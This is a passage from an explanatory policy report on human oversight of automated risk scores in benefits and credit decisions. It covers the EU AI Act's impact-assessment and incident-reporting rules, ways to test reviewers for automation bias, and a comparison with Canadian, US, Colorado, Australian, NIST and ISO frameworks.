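The 2026 amendments may make the rights assessment more routine. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that deployers may now refer to the data protection impact assessment they often already have to write, or copy in the relevant parts. Under the earlier wording, the rights assessment was meant to complement the data protection assessment. The EU's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is sensible, but an assessment written mainly about how an office handles personal data may contain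 little about whether reviewers can spot a false flag.

In most cases, the deployer must send the results of its impact assessment to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. It does not have to wait for permission, whereas Green's proposal for institutional oversight would let an outside body refuse it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum for public bodies, so member states can demand more rigorous scrutiny before a system is used. On this reading, the Netherlands could require its tax authority to test its reviewers before launching another risk model. The rules for providers, by contrast, are the same across the EU.

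### Article 73: reporting serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority where they occurred. An incident is serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or, most importantly for risk scores, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

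The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement across several countries. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

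The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and had apparently not finished it by December 2026. In one example from the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a credit score wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan because of it. The draft treats this as harm that the system caused indirectly, even though the lender made the decision.

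That applicant's case would probably still go unreported. Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale". A credit tool that excludes everyone from certain neighbourhoods would count. Reporting could therefore expose missing context, a wrong target or faulty data when they shut out a whole group, but not errors scattered among unrelated people.

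The 450 wrongly flagged shift workers are a borderline case. They are a large group, but the law does not generally protect people from discrimination based on working hours. The draft also defines a malfunction as a system not working as intended, or falling short of its documented performance. If 30% of flags are right, as documented, the provider can say that nothing has malfunctioned. But the draft lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents, so a regulator could disagree.

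The draft guidance excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by the system's users. A provider whose tool wrongly flagged a claim could therefore argue that the caseworker caused the harm by upholding the flag. If that argument succeeded, the guidance would create another moral crumple zone, with the caseworker blamed for the tool's error, and the authority would have no record of the incident. The credit example supports the opposite reading, and the final version could settle the question by listing reliance on a wrong score as an expected error.

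### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that regulators' traditional compliance tests do not easily cover oversight duties such as staying aware of over-reliance. The paper compares simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, with experiments, which can show it but take far more effort and depend on the setting.

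A checklist for the benefit office might have four questions:

- Has every reviewer completed training on automation bias?
- Can a reviewer clear a flag without a supervisor's approval?
- Does the screen show the inputs behind the score?
- Does the office have a procedure for stopping the tool?

An inspector could complete this checklist in an afternoon, and any "no" would be useful to know. Asking the second question would have exposed a problem in Poland's job centres, where some managers discouraged or banned overrides. But an office could answer "yes" to all four questions even if its reviewers could not tell false flags from correct ones. The EDPS considers many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems overly optimistic, and an inspector using a checklist built on such assumptions would be relying on them too.

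An organisation could measure its reviewers directly by experiment, for example by mixing old claims of known status into their caseloads. If reviewers clear 60% of false flags and 20% of correct ones, estimating both rates to within five percentage points would take about 370 false flags and 250 correct ones. At two hours per thorough check, that is about 1,240 hours, or roughly nine months of one employee's time.

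To measure automation bias, the office also needs to know how often reviewers make mistakes without a flag. It could give the same correct claims to two groups of reviewers and show the flag to only one group. If reviewers wrongly refuse 40% of the claims with the flag and 30% without it, the flag accounts for the ten-point difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the office would need about 350 decisions from each group, and more if each reviewer's decisions tend to be similar.

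These experiments have other difficulties besides cost. Reviewers cannot usefully phone a claimant about a case that closed two years ago, so a test with old files may leave out the step that recovers missing context. The office would have to supply the answers that claimants gave at the time. Staff who know they are in a test may also be more careful than usual. A provider cannot test once for all its customers, because a result from an office that allows two hours per file is a poor guide to one that allows four minutes.

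Someone also has to decide when to repeat the test. Retraining the model, hiring new staff or changing the benefit rules could each invalidate an old result.

A regulator cannot set a pass mark for the accuracy of review without first deciding how bad each kind of error is, and the Act does not specify this. In the invented office, for example, whether review does less harm than paying every flagged claim depends on how bad a missed wrong payment is compared with a wrongful refusal.

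A sensible compromise would be to use checklists for tools that can do little damage and require experiments for tools that can lead to people losing their home or liberty. Random audits of real decisions could show whether performance holds up between tests. The draft European standard may move in this direction. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on "Testing for automation bias", though it is less than a page long. Other clauses cover overloaded reviewers and keeping the two reviewers of a biometric match independent. The drafters could still change any of these clauses.

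### How other frameworks compare

Some countries outside Europe also require human involvement by law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among those with similar but less specific rules. The six frameworks below differ in how much they leave the organisation to decide.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, binds federal departments. A department fills in a questionnaire to place its system at one of four impact levels, from level I for brief, reversible effects to level IV for permanent ones. The system can decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data, so a Canadian system like Robodebt would have needed an assessment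 before it started.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to apply its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As in the EU, a system still counts as high-impact when a person is involved. Agencies must test the AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and train and assess the people who operate it. They must stop using any system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

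Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the required impact assessments and risk management programmes. It relies more on notices and on the affected person, who can ask for human review after an adverse decision. The company has to provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable, so a lender could try to refuse because of the cost.

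Australia's royal commission on Robodebt wanted a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and a year later it began consulting on the framework. A more modest change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. Such a notice would have done little for Robodebt's recipients, because they needed to know about the income averaging and a privacy policy can comply without giving that kind of detail.

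The other two frameworks are voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that performs badly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how to run a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. Separate guidance on human oversight, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was still a draft, open for comments until February 2026.

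| Framework | Who must review | With what authority | Must anyone test whether review works? | Who may halt the system | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competent, trained staff of the deployer | To disregard, override or reverse the output | Not expressly | The overseer, using a stop function; the deployer must suspend a risky system | Yes, from December 2027 for most risk scores |
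| Canada's directive | A person, at levels III and IV | To make the final decision | No, the tests concern the system | The department | Yes, for federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained staff of the agency | To intervene | Partly: agencies must assess operators | The agency, which must stop a system that does not comply | Yes, for federal agencies, with waivers |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A person, if someone asks after an adverse decision | To reconsider the decision | No | No specific role | Yes, from January 2027 |
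| Australia's Privacy Act change | Nobody | None | No | No specific role | Yes, from 10 December 2026 |
| NIST framework | Whoever the organisation chooses | Whatever the organisation sets | Recommended, but with no set method | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever the organisation chooses | Whatever the organisation sets | Audits cover the management system, not reviewers' accuracy | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | Only if a contract or law requires it |

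None of the seven expressly requires an organisation to measure how many wrong scores its reviewers catch. The US memorandum comes closest, since an agency could assess its operators by giving them cases with known errors, but it could also give them a multiple-choice test on the software.

The binding rules also don't cover many of the offices that score people. Michigan's unemployment agency is not a federal agency, so it could launch a successor to MiDAS without following the memorandum. The state food-stamp offices now buying AI to find payment errors don't have to follow it either. These state agencies could adopt the NIST framework voluntarily. A state legislature could also fund such a tool only if the staff who will check its flags are tested first, which would cost little compared with refunding tens of thousands of people.
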